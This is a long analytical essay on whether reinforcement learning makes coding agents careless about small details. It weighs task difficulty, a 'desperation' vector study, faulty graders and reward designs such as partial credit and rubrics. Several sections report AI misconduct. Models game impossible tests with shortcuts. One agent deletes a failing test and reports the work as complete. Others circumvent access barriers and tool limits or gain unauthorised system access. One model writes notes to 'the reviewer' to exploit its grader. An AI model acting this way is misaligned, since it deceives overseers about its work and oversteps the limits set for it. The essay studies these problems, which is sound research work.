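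A direct test would take a company's model from just before and just after RL, give both versions the same short requests for web pages, and have people check the pages for missing details without knowing which version made them. The test would need to be fairly large. If RL reduced the share of pages with a confirmation message from 50% to 45%, a test with 420 pages from each version, the size of MathIF, would detect the drop only about 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the test would need about 1,560 pages from each version.

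## Does training on very hard tasks make models fixated on finishing?

The essay calling for companies to do less RL is about more than neglected details. Its author thinks heavy RL changes what a model cares about, which would affect its behaviour everywhere. The idea resembles Sutskever's remark about single-mindedness, but the essay also proposes a mechanism.

The argument starts with companies favouring training tasks that a model usually fails, because models supposedly learn most at the edge of their ability. These tasks are so hard that attempts which put effort into anything besides passing tend to fail and get no reward, so training reinforces the attempts aimed only at passing. Eventually the model's other habits and values give way to an obsession with completing the task. Here, completing the task means doing whatever seems likely to satisfy the grader.

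The essay borrows an analogy in which a child who finds school so easy that grades are no worry has energy left to develop in other ways, unlike a child who can barely pass.

### Does difficulty put more pressure on details?

The covariance formula can test part of this argument. Let p be the pass rate, q₁ the share of passing rollouts that contain some detail, and q₀ the share of failing rollouts that contain it. With GRPO's advantages and large groups:

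Cov(f, A) = √(p(1 − p)) × (q₁ − q₀)

The square root of p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate, is 0.43 for a task it passes once in four tries and 0.12 for a task it passes once in 64. So if attention to a detail is equally associated with failure on both tasks, a training step on the harder task discourages that attention less than a third as strongly.

The spare-effort argument works only if the gap between q₁ and q₀ is more than 3.5 times as wide on the harder task as on the easier one. That could happen when turns are limited, since an agent capped at 20 turns has room for three turns of tidying on a task that needs ten, but not on one that needs 19. A one-line confirmation message takes almost no effort on either task, so the argument doesn't explain why an agent would leave it out.

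### How hard are the training tasks?

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, the source of the essay's claim about task difficulty, lists guesses about why models game their graders. It calls these guesses speculative, but treats it as well established that the ideal training task is one the model "fails almost all of the time". An example would be a task the model probably fails on one try but passes at least once in 64 tries.

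Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build training environments. Several wanted tasks to have a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task that the model never passes may be impossible, and the model learns nothing from it under GRPO.

One person described a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reached about 70%. Under that policy, the model keeps training on a task as its pass rate rises from near zero to about 70%. The essay's proposed remedy, tasks that a model passes about once in four tries, already falls within this range.

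Academic work doesn't clearly show that the hardest tasks work best either. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which RLVR worked best on problems that were neither already solved nor impossible, which is a wide range. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cites another study in which gains peaked at moderate difficulty. That is consistent with the formula, since √(p(1 − p)) is largest when the model passes half the time. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), RLVR tends to reinforce problems that the model could already solve often and neglect those it rarely solved.

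So models probably fail many of their training tasks more often than they pass them, but "almost all of the time" looks like an exaggeration. The hardest tasks may also affect a model less than you would expect from their number.

### The desperation finding

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* also makes a psychological version of the argument, in which hard tasks make models desperate and desperation makes them cheat. It relies on Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result was a vector, a pattern of activity whose strength they could measure in other situations.

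They then gave the model coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. One was to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first version was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed but wouldn't work for lists in general. The desperation vector was weak during the first attempt, grew stronger after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

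The model gamed the tests more often when the researchers strengthened this vector, and less often when they strengthened the vector for calm. So the link is causal, at least in this model on tasks of this kind. In some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical while it cheated.

These findings fall well short of showing that RL leaves models permanently desperate. The researchers tested a finished model on impossible tasks, whereas a well-made training task has an honest solution, even if it is hard to find. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current text, and the researchers found no sign of a lasting mood stored in the same way. Post-training also made some high-intensity emotions, such as exasperation, less active in Sonnet 4.5, while "gloomy" and "reflective" became more active.

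*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests how a temporary state could have a lasting effect. It describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it was acceptable to write code just for faulty tests. They discarded every answer that did so, then trained a model on the remaining honest answers, without the original permission. The trained model still gamed tests far more often than it otherwise would have, apparently because the reasoning in the honest answers carried the tendency over. If so, RL might reinforce desperation whenever a desperate attempt happens to succeed honestly. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it relies on an inference that models are desperate during RL, and the paper has no measurements of this.

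For small details, it matters more whether desperation narrows a model's attention, as it can in people. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's study, argues that the vectors change the model's output without reorganising its attention and motivation as emotions do in living things. But the desperation vector also became active when Claude noticed, deep into a coding session, that it was using up its token budget, which is the kind of shortage the spare-effort argument depends on.

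To test the connection, researchers could ask a model to build the same settings page with the desperation vector strengthened, weakened and left unchanged, then count the confirmation messages in each version.

### Persistence has its uses

One user who objected to the call for less RL had asked Claude Fable how a video game mechanic worked, which nobody on the internet seemed to know. The model found the game's decompiled source code, got around a limit on requests to the site that hosted it, downloaded 84 megabytes and reported exactly what the game did and when. A model less intent on finishing might have stopped at "nobody knows", which would have been accurate but much less useful.

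Easier tasks might also fail to help. Another reader of the essay asked whether anyone had compared training on tasks with a 25% pass rate and tasks with a 1.5% pass rate, and illustrated the question with made-up numbers. Suppose a model learns ten times as much from a hard task as from an easy one, but the hard task does 100 times as much damage to its behaviour. A company could then use ten times as many easy tasks and get the same gain in ability with a tenth of the damage. But if a hard task did only five times as much damage, the same switch would double the damage. Nobody appears to have run this comparison at equal gains in ability, so the case for easier tasks rests on a guess about how much damage each kind of task does relative to what the model learns from it.

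### Faulty graders

Models may also game graders simply because doing so has worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour to defective training environments, which either let a model cheat or can't be solved without cheating. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable graders.

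Anthropic then trained a large model on 80 real environments that it knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take harmful actions to get them. It misbehaved less before this training. This before-and-after comparison is much better evidence than the essay gives for strain. But Anthropic varied the quality of the graders, not the difficulty of the tasks, so strain could still contribute.

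The two explanations are hard to separate because a search for hard tasks also turns up broken ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are broken, and the model passes them only by cheating, about 2% of the time. If the only other tasks with a 2% pass rate are 50 sound but very hard ones, then half the tasks with that pass rate are broken, compared with 5% overall. Errors can remain even after expert review. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* notes that Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official answers to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems that experts had reviewed. Training models on repaired hard tasks would help to separate the explanations. If the models still learned to game tests, that would suggest strain is a real cause.

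*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers another explanation. Many training environments may have no simulated user a stuck model could report to. An attempt that stops and admits failure then gets no reward, so training discourages stopping. Companies can add tasks that reward an honest "I can't do this", such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. But if all of those tasks are short, the model may learn to admit failure only on short tasks. The paper has no direct evidence about how common such gaps in training are. If they are common, RL would produce models that keep going when they should stop, even if the training tasks were fairly easy.

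### How often do agents overreach?

Developers have published more examples of over-eager behaviour than figures on how often it happens. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind an access barrier and evading the limits of its own browsing tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Similar persistence delighted the user with the video game question, so persistence is a problem when the model fails to recognise that an obstacle is there on purpose.

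In more serious incidents earlier in the year, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic reported that the models were only ever trying to solve their exercises, and that in some cases they tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Tests may make models look more reckless than they are in practice. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The right purpose and a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Some models that press on regardless may therefore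 have misjudged what the testers wanted, since a truly fixated model shouldn't change so much when told the purpose.

Severe cases seem uncommon in ordinary coding. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents severely oversold their success in around 2% of them. One agent was supposed to convert a set of tests, but it deleted one it couldn't get working and reported the conversion as complete.

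*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a much lower figure for a different fault. In Anthropic's monitoring, the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. The gap between these figures may be smaller than it looks because they use different units. If a session contains 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 2% of sessions.

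The notes also include a coding test in which Mythos Preview's rate of destructive actions was 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. If more RL steadily made models more reckless, the newer model should probably have done worse. But Anthropic trains its models against such behaviour, and has found that this training can substantially reduce reward hacking. The improvement suggests that any harm from RL is avoidable, but it doesn't show how much harm RL would have caused without this training.

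### Is a missing message a kind of cheating?

Gaming a test and building a Save button that shows no confirmation message both leave the user with less than the score suggests. But to game a test, a model has to pursue the score against the user's intent, for example by finding a shortcut or deleting a test. A model can leave out a confirmation message without pursuing a score, and one that had never been through RL would also leave it out if it lacked the habit of adding one.

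Pursuing a high score can also lead a model to add small details that users don't want. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also been adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty.

Over-eager agents also seem to fail in the opposite way from careless ones, because they continue when they should stop, while careless agents, like the ones Fu described, stop too soon. Optimizing only for score could explain both failures, since a model doing this would keep working until it predicted that it would pass, and then stop.

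The more likely common cause is weak grading. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* mainly blames the way companies grade tasks that are hard to check. It adds that models barely seem to try on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual writing. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it distinguishes how hard a task is to do from how hard it is to check, which the spare-effort argument conflates. If weak grading is the cause, models should leave out a confirmation message as often on easy tasks as on hard ones, whereas if strain is the cause, they should leave it out mainly after training on hard tasks.

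## What else could explain the missing details?

RL is only one possible reason for a Save button that gives no confirmation. The agent might know too little about the project, or its instructions might discourage extras. Its developer might have put little effort into details like this. Models may also lack taste, or companies may ship too fast for anyone to catch the problem. More than one explanation could be true, and some depend on whether the agent could have noticed the problem.

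### Can agents find the flaws they leave?

A researcher can test whether the agent lacked the ability or the inclination to catch a flaw by questioning it after it finishes the settings page. The first question is open, such as whether a careful colleague would change anything. If the agent points out the silent button, it could have caught the problem earlier. If it doesn't, the researcher asks whether the page gives users enough feedback, and names the flaw if the agent still misses it. An agent that can fix the button only after being told about the flaw has the coding skill but didn't notice the problem.

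Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, ran a similar test on more serious faults. They collected 212 pairs of human-written changes from 35 open-source projects, where the second change fixed a defect that the first had introduced. In one pair, a contributor to Pytest, a testing tool, changed how it recognises a project's private folder of installed packages. The new method looked for a standard marker file that conda, a popular tool, doesn't create. For conda users, Pytest began collecting test files from the installed packages, and the problem surfaced 23 days later.

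The agents received only the original task, with no hint of the defect. On average, the 11 models finished 60.7% of the tasks but finished only 14.8% without the defect, so about three quarters of the finished tasks had at least part of it. When the researchers described the defect, the models fixed it 91.2% of the time.

So the agents could usually write the fix but rarely saw the need for it. If they had only lacked the inclination to look, asking them to should have closed most of the gap. A prompt to anticipate problems raised Claude Opus 5's success rate by 11.32 points, from 24.5% to only about 36%. Such prompts also often made agents finish fewer of the original tasks, and popular add-on instructions for code review didn't help. The main obstacle with defects like these therefore seems to be noticing them.

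Small details may be easier to notice than the defects in this study, which got past the original programmers and, in half the cases, took at least 88 days to repair. For example, anyone who presses a Save button that gives no response can see that nothing happens.

Asking an agent an open question can also underestimate what it can find. In *PROBE* (2026), agents that had to audit a whole codebase reported only a handful of problems and found under 1% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. With a more structured procedure, the best configuration found 20.8%. The agents therefore missed some of the bugs because they stopped looking too soon, much like the early stopping that Fu described.

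An agent can also look in the right place and still miss the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested agents that review other people's changes. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in it in 80.2%, but they identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because its intended behavior was written in both a comment and the description of the change. An agent reviewing its own settings page could make the same mistake if it had written in a comment that the button confirms the save.

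The test also needs some pages with nothing wrong. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) planted defects in changes to ten open-source projects and found that agents working alone usually edited the code even when a change contained no defect. Almost any agent would look observant if every edit counted as noticing something, so a review should count only if it identifies the particular flaw.

The closest evidence on minor flaws is ambiguous. In *CR-Bench* (2026), every review agent found a smaller share of the low-severity defects than of the more severe ones. Minor flaws may be harder to notice, or the agents may have noticed them and judged them not worth reporting.

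### Blind agents and hidden errors

Researchers at Columbia's DAPLab made more than 15 apps with five coding tools to study what goes wrong when people build whole applications with agents. They recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns. Two of these patterns suggest opposite answers to the question of whether agents miss details because they lack the ability to handle them.

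One pattern is errors in layout. When a user asked for a calendar grid, the agent produced the right dates but displayed them in a single vertical line. The researchers think such errors happened because the agents couldn't see the interface. This could also explain the misplaced animation in Every's email app.

This kind of blindness should matter less over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can operate a website and check that its features work. If blindness was the problem, agents that use this ability should make far fewer visual mistakes.

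The other pattern concerns errors. In a journal app, a user pressed a button to generate a summary, and the request failed. The agent's code caught the error and logged it to the developer console, but the user's screen stayed on "Generating…" indefinitely. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, because the agent had anticipated that the request might fail, and displaying a message would have taken perhaps one more line of code.

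Columbia DAPLab concludes that agents prioritise code that runs over code that is correct. A reward that penalises crashes but doesn't depend on what the user sees would encourage this. However, the researchers didn't compare models before and after RL or have human programmers build the same apps. Their tests also date from November 2025, when two of the five tools were running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

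### Missing context

Even an agent that looks carefully may not know what the project needs. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, a January 2026 blog post, the programmer Edward Yang imagines asking an agent for a simple terminal calculator. If the agent also added automated tests, crash reporting and usage data collection, the user would be baffled. But if the user planned to release the calculator publicly, leaving out the tests would be negligent. A senior engineer works out which situation applies, but a helpful assistant must first of all follow the user's instructions.

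Yang suggests that users could write down the context, though they would have to repeat this for every project. They could instead tell the agent how to find things out, but it might then need to talk to people. A third possibility is an agent that stays with a project and keeps learning, as a new employee does.

If agents miss details because they lack context, giving them relevant facts should close the gap. An experiment to test this would have to supply facts, such as "people will pay for this app", without stating requirements, such as "show a message after saving". Stating the requirement would help almost any capable model, including one that had stopped adding such messages unprompted because of RL. If RL is the cause, facts alone should help less.

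Many projects keep a context file, often called AGENTS.md, that agent software loads automatically. It typically describes the codebase and its conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files improved the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files the agents wrote themselves made the results slightly worse, and context files in general raised costs by over 20%.

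*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable benefit in three Python projects either, although the study was too small to rule out a gain of several points.

Both studies mainly measured whether code passed tests, so neither shows whether context leads to more polished work. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed specific instructions in the files well, but that general overviews of the project didn't help. That counts slightly against the missing-context explanation. But such overviews explain how the code is organised, and Yang is more concerned with who will use the program and what the company plans to do with it.

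The explanation also fits some details much better than others. An agent can't guess whether a calculator should collect usage data, but it doesn't need to be told that a Save button should respond. When labels should match the rest of the app, the agent can usually find the context it needs in neighbouring files.

### Instructions to change as little as possible

Yang's baffled user also shows why a company might tell its agent to do only what was asked. Reviewers dislike changes that include things they didn't ask for, and Yao and colleagues noted that agent software often contains instructions to make minimal changes. An agent following such an instruction might leave out the confirmation message on purpose.

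If this explanation is correct, the same model will add more details without the instruction. Removing the instruction should make little difference if RL has weakened the model's habit of adding details.

The closest experiments add instructions instead of removing them, but they show that wording can matter a lot. In SlopCodeBench, a prompt asking for quality made the code much tidier, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files led agents to explore and test more thoroughly. So an instruction to do the minimum could plausibly have a large effect too.

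The coding tools' instructions probably aren't the whole explanation. In their study of unnoticed defects, Patel and colleagues ran closed models in their developers' own coding tools and open models in a lightweight alternative. No model in either group both finished the task and avoided the defect more than a quarter of the time. Instructions found only in the developers' tools can't explain why both groups did poorly, although the lightweight tool might contain similar instructions.

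The instruction's effect might also persist after it is removed. Companies now train models to work with their own tools, so a model may go through RL with a standing instruction to make small changes. If the grader also penalises changes that break other code, the model could learn a habit of restraint that continues without the instruction. A researcher who only edited the prompt would then attribute to RL a habit that the instruction had started.

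### What OpenAI said about GPT-5.2

Companies may neglect some qualities while they work on others. OpenAI admitted to this in January 2026, after users complained that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than GPT-4.5's.

According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers about GPT-5.2's writing, "I think we just screwed that up." He said the company had deliberately put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "we have limited bandwidth here". He said he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

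In that account, the cause is limited effort, not an inherent conflict between coding and writing. IT Brief UK reported that Altman also said intelligence should be "fungible" across such tasks, meaning that a model's ability in one should be usable in another. If he is right, writing should recover in later models without any loss in coding, whereas if the two conflict, coding should get worse as writing improves.

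Some of the missing detail returned within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a model released in March, compared two poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last day at work. GPT-5.2 Instant's poem ended with the explanation that the mailman's hands trembled from "the tenderness of leaving". In GPT-5.3 Instant's poem, he notices that his sack is light and passes a stoop with a chipped blue rail. OpenAI preferred the second poem for its observed detail. It also acknowledged that problems with tone and relevance "don't always show up in benchmarks", which is also true of small details.

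The company chose the two poems itself, so they are weak evidence. The comparison was with GPT-5.2 Instant, not GPT-4.5, the model Altman had promised to beat, and it doesn't show whether the improvement made the model worse at coding.

In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better at understanding what users intend, but the same kind of complaint returned with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In late November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that the new model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do to make the models "nice to work with", and again promised to prioritise this.

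Mowshowitz's judgement draws on user reactions, which were mostly negative. However, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a test of professional work, four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting.

If writing improves when a company works on it, its decline was avoidable. But we would also expect repeated lapses if other qualities tend to suffer during training for coding and reasoning unless developers work to preserve them. Altman didn't say what kind of training the effort went into. If it was mostly RL on coding and reasoning tasks, the company's priorities and its use of RL are parts of the same explanation, because the priorities determined what the training rewarded. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RL.

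### Do models lack taste?

A mathematician argues in a 2026 essay that models lack taste because they have too little control over the experiences they learn from. On this view, the lack of a checkable reward can't be the main reason, because people develop literary or mathematical taste from noisy, partial feedback.

Its central idea is that training mostly shapes whatever the learner actively did to bring about the result. In one experiment, a kitten walked around a chamber while another rode in a gondola and saw the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. A model in pretraining resembles the kitten that rode, because it predicts text it didn't choose. RL lets the model act, but usually on tasks that other people have set. The essay suggests that, similarly, a child who only does assigned science projects learns how to carry out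 projects but not which ones are worth doing.

On this view, a better grader alone won't give a model much taste. Letting the model choose its own projects should help more, even if the final reward is rough. RL should also improve taste more than pretraining, because RL is the stage where the model has some control. If the problem is instead that the reward doesn't depend on small details, a grader that checks for them should be enough.

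The essay supports its argument with analogies and experiments on how models recognise their own writing, but it includes no test of whether control improves taste. It also uses "taste" to mean the ability to judge whether a long and uncertain project will succeed, which writing a confirmation message doesn't require. The explanation is more relevant to a decision like whether an app should have animations at all.

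There is little evidence on whether models have this kind of taste. GPT-6.2 Astra leads TasteVal, a benchmark of taste in experimental research, but Mowshowitz reports doubts that the benchmark measures taste and concerns that some answers had leaked.

### People ship flawed products too

People wrote careless software long before coding agents existed. Django, a widely used framework for building websites, received 4,225 tickets in the five years to August 2026. According to Patel and colleagues, 1,988 of them were classed as bugs, and the project fixed 947 of those, or about one every other day.

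The way a company works strongly affects how many flaws reach users. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a decade at Centaur, which designed processors. Centaur had about as many test engineers as designers, kept roughly 1,000 machines running tests and spent around 55% of its effort on testing. Its engineers didn't review one another's code by default, yet it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu estimates that typical software companies ship perhaps a thousand times as many per person. That is one former employee's rough estimate, but even a much smaller difference would mean that the same programmer could seem more careful at one company than at another.

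Agents make it easy to produce code faster than anyone can check it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human reviewers can't keep up, so companies that insist on human review will have to wait for it. A company that doesn't want to wait may skip the review and ship any code that passes the tests.

Users may not alert the company either. Luu found that a typical major outage affected about 200 users for every support ticket. People have much less reason to report a Save button that gives no feedback, so a company could have thousands of mildly annoyed users and hardly any complaints.

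Fast shipping explains how a flaw reaches users, but not why the agent's draft contained it. If it were the whole explanation, drafts by people and agents would have similar flaws, and equal checking would leave them equally good. Barnett found that agents' changes had a higher rate of later fixes, which is some evidence against this, although maintainers may have checked the agents' work less carefully and people may have given agents different jobs. Hasty shipping doesn't affect METR's studies because reviewers saw the work before release, but the agents had only one attempt.

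The study of unnoticed defects can't supply the missing human baseline, because the researchers selected only changes in which a human programmer had made a mistake. The original programmers therefore avoided none of the defects. The agents avoided some, but that doesn't show they are more careful than people. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to other programmers who don't know about the defects and count how many make the same mistakes.

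## Can small details be built into the reward?

If agents leave out small details because the reward ignores them, rewarding those details should restore them, even with the same amount of RL. Restoring them wouldn't prove that the narrower reward had caused the omissions, because RL can also teach a model to do something it never did before.

### Partial credit for each requirement

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Surge AI tried a reward that depends on how many of a task's requirements the agent meets. Surge AI sells training tasks and data to AI companies, so it stands to gain if such tasks work well. It trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 changes to existing codebases and 700 command-line jobs, all built by experts. The codebase tasks stated their requirements, including edge cases, output formats and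 what had to stay the same, and hidden tests checked each requested feature.

The reward for a codebase task was:

R = G × (requested checks passed / total requested checks)

The reward is the fraction of requested checks passed, multiplied by G, which is 1 if every test of existing behaviour still passes and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing scores 1 × 3/12, or 0.25. An attempt that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 tests of existing behaviour scores 0. The command-line jobs had no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward was the fraction of checks passed.

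Partial credit lets a model learn from a task even when all its attempts fail. If a model passes a hard task 10% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 43% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. With partial credit, an attempt that met eleven requirements still scores higher than one that met nine.

Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards within a group of rollouts can make a single detail matter a lot. Suppose a settings page has 12 checks, one of them for the confirmation message, and all eight rollouts pass the other 11. Four include the message and score 1, while the other four score 11/12. After normalization, their advantages are +1 and −1, as far apart as if half the rollouts had failed completely. But if two of the eight break something and score zero, and the remaining six split evenly over the message, the advantages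 are about 0.68 with it and 0.48 without it, a gap one-tenth as large. So training should push the model hardest to add the message once it can do everything else reliably.

The agent earns no extra reward for details that nobody requested, and it still loses the whole reward if one of them breaks an existing test.

After training, the model improved on all six benchmarks that Surge AI tried. The table leaves out Terminal-Bench 3 because Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of it.

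| Benchmark | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (731 issues) | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 points |
| DeepSWE (113 new features) | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (66 harder tasks) | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (20 whole systems) | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

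Several of these gains could be chance on their own, but together they are very unlikely to be (p < 0.001). The DeepSWE gain may be an underestimate because it is measured against the original model's score on the public leaderboard, and that model scored lower, at 26.5%, in Surge AI's own run.

The original model had usually come close. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the requested checks, and 84% of its failed attempts broke nothing. Surge AI read attempts by both versions at the same tasks and found four faults that the trained model avoided:

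- Dropping a requirement. One task listed 20 requirements for a web service. The original model built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed the 16 of 137 tests that called them.
- Testing only what it had built. Another task concerned default values in both named and anonymous functions. The original model handled only the anonymous kind, and every test it wrote used that kind.
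- Removing something that should have stayed. When the task was to stop a site's pages from shifting as they loaded, the original model deleted two components, although the instructions said to preserve the visible elements.
- Checking work against its own mistake. The original model treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then tested its program on data built from the same assumption.

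Of these, the deleted components are the closest to a small detail. A page can load smoothly without them and still look worse to its users. The trained model fixed the shifting and kept the components.

But Surge AI drew all of these comparisons from tasks that only the trained model had solved. That selection was bound to make the trained model look more careful, and tasks that only the original model had solved might have shown the same faults in the trained model. Surge AI also didn't train a second copy with a pass-or-fail reward, so some or all of the improvement could have come from the tasks rather than the partial credit.

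The more important limitation for small details is that the requirements were written out. The trained model got better at doing everything on a list, but nobody tested whether it also became more likely to add details that weren't listed, such as a confirmation message.

### Grading how the agent works

A rubric reward can cover things a test can't, because another model judges the work against written criteria. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, published in April 2026 by researchers mostly at ByteDance, used rubrics to choose what a 36-billion-parameter coding agent should learn from.

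In the simpler version of the method, the agent proposes several next actions at each step. A grading model gives each action 0 to 4 points on four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. The agent carries out the action with the highest total. The attempt goes into the training data only if it passes the tests. In the other version, the grading model compares stretches of five or seven steps in pairs and has access to the results of each step. In both versions, the grading model also has access to the official fix.

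The researchers collected 500 attempts this way and fine-tuned the agent to imitate them. They left the use of rubrics in RL itself for later work. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* reports these results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Issues solved | Attempts with an avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts selected by tests alone | 36.6% | 32.7% |
| Rubrics, choosing among 3 actions | 39.3% | 31.3% |
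| Rubrics, choosing among 5 actions | 42.6% | 27.8% |
| Rubrics, choosing among 3 five-step stretches | 40.5% | 27.4% |

The agent solved 28.0% before this training. The avoidable errors were recoverable, such as trying to open a file that doesn't exist. So a grader that evaluates the work itself can reduce a habit that the final test result barely penalizes.

The grading model doesn't have to be better at the task than the agent. In a follow-up experiment, the agent solved 48.0% of the issues before training, and the grading model solved 43%. Training with the rubrics raised the agent's score to 50.6%, while with selection by tests alone it scored 46.8%. With 500 test issues, that difference could be luck.

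None of the four criteria concerns the finished product, and the planning criterion might even work against small details. It favoured actions that advanced the fix over "peripheral or cosmetic" ones, and the researchers attribute some of the agent's efficiency to it. An agent that spent a step making two labels match could lose points. If the people who write a richer reward value speed, it can therefore suppress details more strongly than a test suite does.

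### Grading a page by using it

A reward for web pages comes much closer to the silent Save button. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, to build and modify websites. For each training task they turned the request into a checklist of requirements, and after each attempt a separate program built the site, opened it and scored it:

R = G × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ)

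Here v is how well the site meets a requirement, from 0 to 1, and w is that requirement's weight. The weights add to 1. G is 1 if the site builds and displays properly and 0 otherwise. Suppose saving an address has a weight of 0.5, matching the reference design 0.3 and confirming the save 0.2. A page that saves correctly, half matches the design and gives no confirmation would score 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 0.65. Ordinary code checks some requirements, a comparison with a reference image covers others, and a model that can read images judges qualities that neither method can measure.

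Building a website takes many steps, and a single score at the end doesn't show which ones helped. The researchers split long attempts into segments and estimated, at each boundary, how much of the required content was on the page. They gave a higher advantage to segments followed by more progress and a lower one to the others, keeping the average for the whole attempt unchanged. Without this adjustment, the model's average score on Vision2Web, a benchmark for building sites from screenshots, was 52.6 instead of 62.4.

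The overall gains are large, but both benchmarks give zero to any site the model fails to deliver in working order. The last two columns divide each score by the share of sites delivered, which gives the approximate average score for working sites.

| Measure | Before | After | Before, working sites | After, working sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision2Web, average | 41.1 | 62.4 | 85 | 78 |
| Webdev-Bench, requirements met | 64.8 | 72.8 | 68 | 73 |
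| Webdev-Bench, appearance | 77.9 | 81.9 | 82 | 82 |
| Webdev-Bench, functions | 68.8 | 73.8 | 72 | 74 |
| Webdev-Bench, interaction | 79.8 | 90.8 | 84 | 91 |

On Vision2Web, the share of sites delivered rose from 48.5% to 80.3% after training, which accounts for the entire improvement. Working sites scored lower on average than before, but this doesn't show that the model became careless, because the extra sites may have been the harder ones.

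The results were more encouraging on Webdev-Bench, which Dou and colleagues created themselves. The model already delivered 95% of the sites before training. After training, working sites scored about seven points higher on interaction, the category most relevant to what happens when someone presses a button, while appearance didn't change. But the benchmark has only 40 tasks, and the main results don't separate details the request stated from those it only implied. The training methods compared all used the same reward, so the comparisons don't show how a plain pass-or-fail reward would have done.

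In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team found that a web page grader worked better as a reward when it used the page. The team compared graders that looked at code and screenshots with one that clicked, typed and scrolled in a real browser, then judged recordings of what happened. When the reward came from graders that couldn't interact with the page, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. With the browser-based grader, output length stayed stable and the trained model did better on new tasks.

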